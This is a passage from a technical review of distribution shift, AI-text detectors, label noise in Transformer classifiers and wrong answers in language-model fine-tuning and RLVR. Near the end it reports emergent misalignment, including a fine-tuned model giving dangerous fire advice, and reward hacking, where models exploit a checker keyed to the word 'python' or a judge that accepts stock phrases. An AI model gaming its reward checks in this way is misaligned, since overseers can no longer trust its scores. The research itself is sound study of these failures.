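| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The "73% average loss" in the abstract is the average of the three loss rates. It means that an average of 73% of comparisons were lost, some perhaps by a narrow margin, not that performance fell by 73%.

The size of the shift does not explain the differences between the rows. Prompts were slightly more similar across user groups than across time periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. The design of the splits is a likely reason. In the time splits, the oracle trained on every month up to the test month, including the months the other model had trained on, so their training data largely overlapped. The user-group splits lacked this overlap. The oracle's training prompts and the test prompts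 also came from the same group of users, and frequent users often reused templates, so the oracle may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

The pattern is more regular within each split. In the split by time, loss rates rose with the gap between training and test prompts. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, unusually high for two places, and a model trained on the Tokyo prompts and tested on the California ones lost 77% of comparisons instead of the usual 88%. Language may account for part of the effect of place, since one published example from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English. The results apply to small models tuned on narrow slices of data and do not measure how much a large general-purpose assistant would lose.

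### New numbers in familiar problems

A language model might solve a well-known problem because it has seen it before. Changing only the numbers tests this, as the method stays the same but the old answer no longer works. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the change. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A language model first turns this into a formula,

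$$\text{total}=a+\frac{a}{d},$$

with $a=48$ and $d=2$, and a program checks that it gives the published answer, 72. The language model then proposes new values, here $a=30$ and $d=5$, and the program computes the new answer, 36. Finally, the language model lists the phrases to replace, so that "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many", and the program makes the replacements.

Barker and colleagues started from problems that GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI, had answered correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent. MAWPS and MultiArith contain shorter and more regular problems than GSM8K.

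| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3 | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0 | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4 | 74.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 |

The first two columns cover different sets of problems. The originals are a sample of 2,000, while the new versions come from the 732 problems that passed every automatic check, which are only 39% of those GPT-OSS had solved. GPT-OSS had answered all 732 originals correctly, so its accuracy fell by 12.2 points on the new versions. This drop may overstate the effect of the new numbers, because a model that solves a problem once can fail on a second attempt.

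Barker and colleagues also subtract the other two models' scores from 100%, which gives drops of 19.4 and 25.8 points. But these models had not solved all the original problems, so their true drops are unknown without their scores on those 732 original problems.

Newer models differ sharply in how well they handle altered programming problems. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what happens when a short program runs. On altered versions of the problems, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 99%. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and nominally weaker model, stayed at about 97%. High accuracy on the original problems therefore did not predict which model would withstand the change.

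### Detectors of AI-written text

Programs that detect AI-written text have to keep up with changes in both the text's topics and the models that write it. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on each of four detection benchmarks and tested each version on all four. On the benchmark it was fine-tuned on, RoBERTa matched or beat most of the specialised detectors.

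They measured detection with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random machine-written text gets a higher score than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured the share of machine-written texts that score above a threshold set so that only 1% of human-written texts trigger a false alarm.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false alarms |
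|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | MIRAGE | 0.976 | 78.4% |
| MIRAGE | FAID | 0.920 | 4.2% |
| MAGE | MAGE | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE | IntelLabs | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MAGE | FAID | 0.718 | 3.8% |

The detector that moved from MIRAGE to FAID still ranked texts fairly well overall, but it caught only 4.2% of machine texts. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a teacher or journal editor can use only thresholds that produce very few false accusations. If a small share of human texts gets the highest scores, the threshold has to be set above those scores, and most machine texts then fall below it. The move from MAGE to IntelLabs gave almost the same AUROC, but the detector caught more than twelve times as large a share of machine texts.

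Shen and colleagues then changed only the topic. MAGE covers ten domains, including news summaries, restaurant reviews and stories. They trained detectors on nine domains and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The average AUROC was 0.934, and the detectors caught 58.8% of machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. But the detectors also gave 60.4% of the human-written texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written.

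Results in real use could therefore be worse than those measured at 1% false alarms. Finding the threshold that gives 1% false alarms in a new domain requires human texts from that domain. Someone without such texts who labelled everything scoring above 0.95 as machine-written would have mislabelled most of the human texts. Combining the original detector's predictions with ten labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the share of machine texts caught to 69.0%.

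### When the training text is unknown

All these tests assume that the new text differs from what the model was trained on. As with images, this is hard to check when the training data are secret. The data may include GSM8K problems with their answers, or conversations from WildChat, which is public. They almost certainly include misspelled web pages, so the model may already be familiar with typing errors.

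Nobody outside OpenAI can remove suspect texts from GPT-5.4's training data and retrain it, as researchers did with LAION and CLIP. Outsiders can compare test texts with a public dataset that they assume resembles the training data, or measure the probability the model assigns to the test texts. Seegmiller and Preum tried the second method with fine-tuned models and found that it barely separated shifted prompts from random ones. They suspect that pre-training had already covered much of the material.

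As with LAION-C, accuracy may fall only because the new text is harder. A related problem is explaining why accuracy holds up. Zhu and colleagues imitated the errors of scanning software, such as confusing similar characters. These errors split words into more tokens than typing errors did, yet Llama-3.3-70B lost little accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the tokens followed patterns that also appeared in the model's training text. This is plausible, since the web holds many scanned documents, but testing it would require access to that text.

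### Shifts that the model's representation misses

When researchers do have texts from both distributions, they can try to predict a model's performance on the new one without labelling it. The standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new texts. With $P$ as the training distribution and $Q$ as the new one, the expected loss on $Q$ is

$$R_Q=\mathbb{E}_P[\alpha\,L],\qquad \alpha=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

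if the relation of label to text stays the same. A text three times as common in $Q$ as in $P$ counts three times.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) argues that reweighting corrects only the observable part of a shift. In practice the weights come from a numerical representation of the text, such as BERT's vectors. If the representation omits something that differs between $P$ and $Q$, the weights cannot account for it. The missing information may also lie outside the text, such as who wrote it or what the writer intended.

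Suppose a classifier gets 5% of sincere reviews wrong and 45% of sarcastic ones. Sarcastic reviews make up 10% of $P$ and 50% of $Q$, but the representation does not record sarcasm, and the reviews look alike in every other respect. All the weights are then 1. The predicted error on $Q$ is the same as on $P$, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45% = 9%, but the true error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45% = 25%.

Lin and colleagues bound the worst case by adding a penalty to the standard estimate:

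$$\text{worst-case loss}=\text{adjusted estimate}+\rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

Two of the five factors come from the data. $\sigma$ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, and $\nu$ grows as the observable weights become more uneven. The other three describe the missing information. $C_Y$ measures how much of the unexplained loss this information would explain, and $C_D$ measures how much more uneven it would make the weights. $\rho$ is the correlation between these two effects. The penalty is large only if the missing information both affects the model's errors and differs between the distributions.

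In the sarcasm example, $\sigma$ is about 0.286, $\nu$ is 1, $C_Y$ is about 0.42, $C_D$ is about 1.33 and $\rho$ is 1. The penalty is 0.16, which raises the estimate from 9% to the true 25%. The match is exact because we know what was missing in this example. In practice, users have to guess $\rho$, $C_Y$ and $C_D$. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features, measuring their influence, and assuming that the unknown features have about as much.

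They tried the method with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems that they expected to be in its training data, and on two altered versions. One changes details such as the numbers, and the other also changes how the problems must be solved. The standard estimate was too optimistic on both, especially the second. The bound reached the true score once they assumed that the missing information was strong enough. But they found the required strength by raising it until the bound met the known score, so this experiment does not test how well the bound predicts an unknown score.

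Whatever strength is chosen, the bound also requires that every kind of text in $Q$ have some chance of appearing in $P$, and that the relation between label and input stay the same once the missing information is included. A word coined after the training data were collected violates the first condition.

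## How Transformer classifiers learn from wrong labels

As in the film-review example, wrong labels usually do more harm when they are concentrated than when they are spread evenly.

### The noise transition matrix

A noise transition matrix $T$ records where the labels go. Its entry

$$T_{ij}=P(\tilde y=j\mid y=i)$$

is the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. Every row adds up to one, and the diagonal holds the correct labels. Take three classes of news in the order business, technology, science, with 20% of the labels wrong. Symmetric noise splits the errors evenly. Confusable-pair noise sends them all to one partner, here business to technology, technology to science, and science to technology:

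$$T_{\text{sym}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}\qquad T_{\text{pair}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2&0\\0&0.8&0.2\\0&0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

A learner with plenty of data can predict the most common label for each kind of input. It will still be right as long as the correct label is the most common one in its row. Under symmetric noise at rate $\eta$ with $K$ classes, each wrong label has probability $\eta/(K-1)$, so the condition is

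$$1-\eta>\frac{\eta}{K-1}\iff (K-1)(1-\eta)>\eta\iff \eta<\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

Under pair noise, the only possible wrong label has probability $\eta$, so the condition is $1-\eta>\eta$, or $\eta<1/2$. With ten classes, a learner could in principle cope with almost 90% symmetric noise but less than 50% pair noise. With two classes, the two kinds are identical and the limit is 50%. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) gives the same two limits as conditions for a loss function to be noise-tolerant, meaning that the best model on noisy labels is also the best on clean ones.

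Below the limit, the size of the lead still matters. With three classes and 40% noise, the correct label leads the next most common label by 60% to 20% under symmetric noise and by 60% to 40% under pair noise. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, divide this lead by the lead the correct label would have in clean data and call the result the relative signal strength, $\kappa$. Here $\kappa$ is 0.4 for symmetric noise and 0.2 for pair noise. In their bound on the extra error, the part that depends on the number of examples $n$ is proportional to $\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{1/n}$, so halving $\kappa$ quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee.

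The theory of Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also covers instance-dependent noise, where the matrix changes from input to input. The correct label must then be the most likely one for each input, not just for each class on average. Suppose annotators label 20% of all wolves as dogs, but 70% of wolves that wear a collar. Most wolves are still labelled correctly, but a learner will call collared wolves dogs, and no method that sees only these labels can be sure of doing better. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, training as if there were no noise is close to the best any method can guarantee.

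These limits apply to a learner that finds the most common label. During fine-tuning, a Transformer usually has one label for each text and enough weights to memorise that label, right or wrong. Whether it learns the common pattern or memorises the errors depends on how training proceeds.

### Fitting, settling and memorisation

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in CoNLL03, a collection of news texts, after randomly changing up to half of the training labels. They tracked its scores on the training and validation data over many epochs, or passes through the training set.

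During the fitting phase, the training and validation scores rise quickly as BERT learns patterns that explain many examples at once. Both scores then stay level for several epochs during the settling phase. BERT has not yet fitted the wrong labels, and its predictions match them less often than random guesses would. With 30% noise, validation performance in this phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. More noise shortens the phase. In the memorisation phase, the training score rises again as BERT fits the wrong labels, and the validation score falls.

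Wrong labels also stand out during settling because BERT's loss on them is high. After four epochs, a simple cut-off on the loss picked them out with an F1 score of 94% at 10% noise and 98% at 50% noise. (F1 combines the share of flagged labels that are really wrong with the share of wrong labels that the method flags.)

Tänzer and colleagues attribute the settling phase to pre-training. A network with the same architecture but random starting weights had no such phase, and fitted more and more of the wrong labels as training went on. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two other pre-trained Transformers, went through the same three phases as BERT. A convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet did not go through them when fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels. That comparison changed the architecture, the data and the task together, so it does not show which of them matters.

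A model that learns frequent patterns first has trouble telling a rare class from a handful of wrong labels, so it is slow to learn both. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences containing one class of name, BERT needed about 25 remaining sentences to predict that class at all, and about 100 before its score levelled off.

### Random errors and rule-made errors

Tänzer and colleagues used only random errors and picked the best checkpoint with clean validation labels. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) also tested other kinds of noise, and their validation labels had the same kinds of errors as their training labels. They added random errors to AG-News, a set of news articles in four classes, and to IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews. They also used Yorùbá and Hausa news headlines labelled with simple rules, a method called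 weak supervision. One rule assigned the class "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Stopped early" means the checkpoint with the best validation score, and "trained to the end" means training until the loss on the noisy labels stopped falling.

| Training labels | Clean labels | Noisy, stopped early | Noisy, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
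| AG-News, 40% symmetric | 94.4 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| AG-News, 70% symmetric | 94.4 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| AG-News, 40% pair | 94.4 | 92.3 | 76.1 |
| IMDB, 40% flipped | 94.0 | 85.9 | 65.1 |
| Yorùbá, 33% wrong from rules | 74.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| Hausa, 50% wrong from rules | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

With 70% symmetric noise and four classes, a news item keeps its correct label 30% of the time and gets each of the three wrong labels 23% of the time. This small difference was enough for the classifier to reach 85.5% accuracy with early stopping. As training continued, it memorised the wrong labels and its accuracy fell by almost half.

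Stopping training early made no difference on the Hausa headlines. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues found that when they stopped training, the losses for right and wrong labels hardly overlapped on AG-News but overlapped much more for the rule-made labels. A rule makes the same mistake on every text that contains the same keyword, so BERT can learn the mistake as easily as it learns the topic.

Two other differences probably contribute. In the Hausa training set, the correct label is not the most common one for news about Nigeria, so the condition on the transition matrix fails for this class. The training sets are also much smaller, with 2,045 texts for Hausa and 1,340 for Yorùbá, compared with 108,000 for AG-News, which leaves fewer correct labels to offset the errors, whatever their source.

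The paper concludes that four existing methods for handling label noise do not improve BERT's peak accuracy. The one clear exception in its results is at 45% pair noise on AG-News, where a method that used the true transition matrix raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9%, but nobody would have that matrix in practice. On the labels made by rules, the largest gain was 1.2 points, and one method lowered accuracy on Hausa from 47.0% to 31.7%.

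### Real errors in the same sentences

*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) removed the difference in dataset size. It took 5,885 sentences from the CoNLL data that Tänzer and colleagues had used and collected six sets of real but faulty labels for them. Each set was paired with two simulations. One spread errors uniformly over the classes, and the other copied the real set's transition matrix but chose the affected words at random.

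The model was a large multilingual version of RoBERTa, trained for ten epochs. With clean labels it reached an F1 score of 94.0 on the test set.

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | F1, real errors | F1, same transition matrix | F1, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, best answer | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
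| Matching with a knowledge base | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

Real label errors lower performance by about 17 points more than uniform ones on average. Simulated errors that copy the transition matrix reproduce about 14 points of that gap, so which classes get confused matters more here than which particular words annotators get wrong. This split is approximate, because copying the matrix word by word produced somewhat more wrong names than the real sets contain. The remaining 2.5-point gap between real and copied errors is therefore probably an underestimate.

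Many real label errors are omissions. In the labels from the knowledge base, 65% of the errors were unmarked names. The model trained on these labels found only 14% of the names in the "miscellaneous" class, compared with 86% when trained on clean labels, but 99% of those it marked were correct. It seems to have learned that such names usually go unmarked.

Merdjanovska and colleagues then trained for 100 epochs and compared the model's predictions on the training sentences with the faulty and the correct labels. With simulated errors, the predictions at first matched the correct labels more often than the faulty ones, as in Tänzer and colleagues' settling phase. With real errors, they matched the faulty labels more often from the start. Even choosing the best epoch with the clean test set raised the average F1 score by less than a point.

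Merdjanovska and colleagues call this immediate memorisation, but some of it may be ordinary pattern learning. If annotators regularly mark "Swiss" as a place, a model can learn to label nationality adjectives as places, including new ones. In the four sets with more than 30% noise, performance also fell on names absent from the training data. This fits pattern learning, because a model that only stored individual errors would not be expected to get new names wrong.

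### Confusable options in a newer encoder

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) found the same difference between scattered and concentrated errors in a more recent model, Laya. Laya reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a ticket, and picks one of the options. It is built on ModernBERT-large, an encoder with about 395 million parameters. A language model wrote and labelled the 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages.

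To create confusable-pair noise, Khan and Misri replaced each chosen label with the wrong class that models trained on clean labels gave the highest probability. For example, a label for login problems might become one for passwords. The last column shows results for a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on counts of words and short character sequences.

| Training labels | ModernBERT accuracy | Change | Word-count classifier |
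|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | | 85.9% |
| 10% symmetric | 86.7% | −0.2 | 82.8% |
| 20% symmetric | 83.5% | −3.4 | 79.1% |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1% | −8.7 | 66.4% |
| 20% confusable-pair | 79.4% | −7.4 | 75.8% |

The change at 10% noise is too small to detect, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. At 20%, confusable-pair noise caused a drop more than twice as large as symmetric noise did.

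Each ModernBERT result with noisy labels comes from a single run. Four runs with clean labels differed by only 0.1 points, but a different random choice of wrong labels might change the noisy results more. Khan and Misri also identified the confusable options from the clean models' answers to the test messages. This may have made pair noise look more harmful than it is, because they aimed the errors at confusions that the test contains. All the messages are synthetic and come from one generator, so the results may not carry over to real customers or human annotators.

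Pair noise concentrates a class's wrong labels on one other class, which also resembles the correct one. Khan and Misri did not test a fixed but dissimilar partner, so they cannot separate the effect of concentration from that of similarity. On AG-News, 40% pair noise hurt BERT no more than symmetric noise did when training stopped early. However, AG-News has 38 times as many training texts as Khan and Misri's dataset, and the amount of training data affects how much noise hurts. When Khan and Misri used half of their training messages, 20% symmetric noise lowered the score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4.

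Label noise also changed ModernBERT from overconfident to underconfident. With clean training labels, its average confidence was 6.6 percentage points higher than its accuracy. With 40% symmetric noise, its average confidence was about 54%, while its accuracy was 78%. The lower confidence makes sense, since a model whose probabilities matched the noisy labels perfectly would give the correct option a probability of only 60%. Part of the change may also come from the final adjustment of the probabilities, which used some of the same noisy labels.

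Khan and Misri did not check how many of the wrong labels ModernBERT had fitted, so the losses could come from memorising those labels, from learning the confusion as a pattern, or from having fewer correct examples.

### The claim that older models cope better

In Khan and Misri's experiment, the word-count classifier lost more performance than the Transformer at every noise level. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, concluded the opposite. They trained ten models on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, with 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the labels flipped. By their measure, pre-trained Transformers were less robust than both LSTMs and simple models that add up word vectors.

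Their measure explains much of the disagreement. It divides the change in the noise rate by the change in accuracy, so a model scores well if its accuracy barely changes, even if that accuracy is low. In one set of results, 30% noise lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.9% to 88.7%, and that of a model that sums word vectors from 80.8% to 80.5%. RoBERTa therefore scores 30/6.2, or about 5, and the simpler model scores 30/0.23, or about 130, but RoBERTa was 8 points more accurate on the noisy data.

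In the paper's second set of results, RoBERTa scored only 69.8% at 30% noise, well below an LSTM's 82.9%. This gap may not be real, because there are signs of failed training runs. With two classes, flipping 70% of the labels is the same as reversing the class names and then flipping 30%, so a model should do equally well in both cases once the reversal is allowed for. But RoBERTa scored 50.9% at 70% noise, which is chance level, and 94.0% at 90%. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues' BERT, a smaller model, reached 85.9% on IMDB with 40% of the labels flipped.

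Two-class data is also a harder setting than CoNLL03, where Tänzer and colleagues found almost no loss. At 30% noise with two classes, the correct label outnumbers the wrong one by 70% to 30%. With more classes, random errors are divided among several wrong labels, so the correct label has a larger lead over each of them. The evidence in Mishra and colleagues supports the narrower claim that a model's accuracy on clean labels does not predict how much accuracy it will lose when trained on wrong ones.

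### Vision Transformers

In tests on images, Vision Transformers show no clear advantage over convolutional networks. In *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise*, Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) trained two sizes of Vision Transformer and ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on chest X-rays in three classes and microscope images of tissue in nine classes. They added up to 90% symmetric noise to the labels.

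Without pre-training, the two designs did about equally well on the X-rays. On the tissue images, ResNet18 did better, and its lead over the smaller Transformer was statistically significant at noise rates from 50% to 80%. The larger Transformer ended training well below its best score on these images, which suggests that it had memorised wrong labels.

Khanal and colleagues then pre-trained the Transformers on the same medical images by having them reconstruct hidden patches. This step uses no labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it. Pre-training improved the best scores on both datasets, most clearly on tissue images with heavy noise, but the larger Transformer still overfitted later in training. Khanal and colleagues did not pre-train ResNet18, so the experiment does not show whether a pre-trained Transformer beats a pre-trained convolutional network.

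*Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its Transformers were more resilient to wrong labels than a plain multilayer network trained with Co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other. However, the comparison uses a weaker baseline than ResNet18 and includes a training method made for noisy labels.

Good features can matter more than the choice of network. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues obtained the best results so far on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR image sets with human labelling errors, by training only a linear classifier on features learned without labels. They took no steps to handle the label noise. A linear classifier on fixed features has far fewer adjustable weights than a whole network, so it has less capacity to memorise individual errors.

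### When memorising errors does no harm

Memorisation lowered accuracy in the experiments on BERT, but it need not always do so. In benign overfitting, a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new data well. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, proved that a single attention layer can do this. Their model is

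$$f(X)=\sum_t s_t\,\nu^{\top}x_t,\qquad s=\text{softmax}(XW^{\top}p).$$

The token vectors $x_t$ are the rows of $X$, and the sign of $f$ gives one of two classes. The vector $p$ corresponds to BERT's extra classification token. The output weights $\nu$ already score the tokens sensibly and stay fixed, so training changes only $W$ and $p$, which determine the attention weights $s_t$.

In every input, one token carries a strong signal $\mu$ for the true class, and another carries a weak signal for the opposite class. The remaining tokens carry a weak signal for the true class or only noise. To fit a correct label, attention selects the token with the strong signal. To fit a wrong label, it has to select the token with the opposite-class signal, which it can do by using the example's random noise to identify that example. A new input has different noise, so attention can still select the token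 with the strong signal.

The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt d},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $d$ the dimension of the vectors. With $n$ training examples, there are three cases:

- If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much larger than $1/n$, the model fits the correct labels, leaves the wrong ones unfitted, and predicts new data well.
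- If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much smaller than $1/n$, but the signal is still strong enough for the theorem's assumptions, the model fits every label and still predicts new data well. This is benign overfitting.
- If the signal is weaker still, with $\text{SNR}^2$ far below $1/\sqrt d$, noise dominates the choice of tokens and overfitting becomes harmful. Sakamoto and Sato argue for this case but do not include it in the theorem.

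Sakamoto and Sato simulated all three cases with 20 examples, four of them mislabelled. With a strong signal, the model fitted only the 16 correct labels and made no errors on new data. With a moderate signal, it fitted all 20 labels and still made no errors on new data. With a weak signal, it fitted all 20 labels, but its test accuracy was 87%.

The theorem assumes a small noise rate, short text, and label errors that are independent of the input. It also requires $\text{SNR}^2\gtrsim d^{-1/4}$, and benign overfitting needs $\text{SNR}^2\ll 1/n$. Both conditions can hold only if the number of training examples $n$ is much smaller than $d^{1/4}$, which is about 5 for BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. This limit is not exact because the theorem does not specify its constants, and in the simulation benign overfitting occurred with 20 examples when $d^{1/4}$ was about 7. Still, ordinary fine-tuning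 with thousands of examples is far outside the conditions of the proof.

The order of events in the theorem also differs from BERT's. The model fits the training labels early and predicts new data well only after much longer training, and the time this takes grows exponentially as $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ shrinks. In Tänzer and colleagues' experiments, BERT predicted new data well first and got worse once it memorised the wrong labels.

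Related proofs relax some of these assumptions. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (2024) trains the attention and output weights together and assumes nothing about how the attention weights behave during training. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also trains both, and finds benign overfitting when $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ is above a constant and harmful overfitting when it is small. However, it defines the signal in each input using the observed label instead of the true one. Flipping a label therefore flips the signal too, so as written, the training set contains no example whose label contradicts its input.

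Sakamoto and Sato also tested pre-trained networks. They reset the attention weights in the last layer of BERT and of a Vision Transformer, then trained only those weights for 2,000 epochs with 10% wrong labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the Vision Transformer fitted almost all the labels, and its test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 training images to 91.4% with 1,000, so the overfitting looks benign. On AG-News, BERT fitted every label, and its accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 texts to 77.6% with 1,000. More data normally helps, so the harm from the extra wrong labels probably outweighed the benefit of the extra correct ones.

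## Wrong answers in the training of generative language models

A wrong class label gives a classifier one wrong target. When developers fine-tune a generative model, every token of the answer is a target. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a language model is trained on an answer claiming that a new lump is always harmless and that seeing a doctor is a waste of money. Training raises the probability of each word in the answer given the words before it. The model can lower its loss by learning a false claim about lumps, a breezy style without caveats, or a general tendency to give careless advice. Only the general tendency would be likely to worsen its answers about tax or fire safety.

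### Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were wrong. In every field except code, they tested obvious and subtle errors separately. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in the same field.

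Ouyang and colleagues describe the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data as insignificant in their results section, and their detailed scores support this. Yet they conclude that 10% wrong data already causes a dramatic decline, and that performance can get ten times worse or more once the share passes 10% to 25%. The table shows how many of about 100 answers were graded poor or dangerous for models trained on obvious errors.

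| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

By this count, the damage is small until about half the training answers are wrong, and then it grows quickly. Subtle errors were less harmful at first. When 75% of the training answers were subtly wrong, the legal model gave 10 poor or dangerous answers, compared with 41 when the errors were not subtle.

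The finance score did fall sharply at 10%. The original GPT-4o gave 89 answers graded excellent, and the model tuned on 10% obviously wrong data gave 16. However, the model tuned on 50% wrong data gave 17, so the wrong answers probably didn't cause the fall. Fine-tuning itself may have caused it, for instance if the correct training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own. The study didn't include a model tuned only on correct answers, which would have settled this.

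Ouyang and colleagues also tested for emergent misalignment, in which a model tuned on a narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated ones. They asked the models questions outside the training topic and had a language model score each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (evil). The "evil rate" is the share of answers scoring 4 or 5. The finance models had an evil rate of zero until more than half of the training answers were wrong. With 90% wrong data, the rate reached 22.5% for obvious errors and 38.9% for subtle ones. One finance model told a user to pour water on a pan of burning oil. The code models showed no emergent misalignment at any share of wrong data.

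Even if a better-controlled study confirmed the 10% threshold, it would not contradict the finding that classifiers lost almost no accuracy with 10% random label errors. Unlike random errors, wrong answers that all play down risks share a pattern, and if they make up 10% of 6,000 examples, the model has 600 examples from which to learn it.

The evaluation may also have hidden some of what the model learned from the wrong answers. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. A model that would otherwise give bad advice one time in five could look almost perfect at this setting. This would help explain why the scores collapse only after wrong answers become the majority.

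### Marking errors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program grades them. The program might compare a final number with an answer key, or run the model's code against tests. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely.

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one question and compares their rewards. Answer $i$ gets the advantage

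$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct:

| Marking | Accepted answers | Rejected answers |
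|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| False positive: one wrong answer accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| False negative: one correct answer rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 |

After the false positive, the update promotes the wrong answer as strongly as the two correct ones. After the false negative, it discourages a correct answer. If the program rejected both correct answers, all eight rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the question.

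Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. If marking errors are random, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is

$$J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR},$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers accepted and FNR the share of correct answers rejected. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language model used as a checker had rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, so $J$ was about 0.50. In theory, the model learns more slowly as $J$ shrinks, stops learning at zero, and gets worse below zero. If both error rates equal $\eta$, then $J=1-2\eta$, which gives the same 50% limit as for two-class label noise.

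Experiments on code generation broadly fit this theory, but $J$ alone doesn't determine the score. At $J=0.3$, a model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with correct marking.

Marking errors that the model can trigger are much more dangerous than random ones. In one experiment in the review, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under correct marking. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another experiment, the judge was a language model that tended to accept stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

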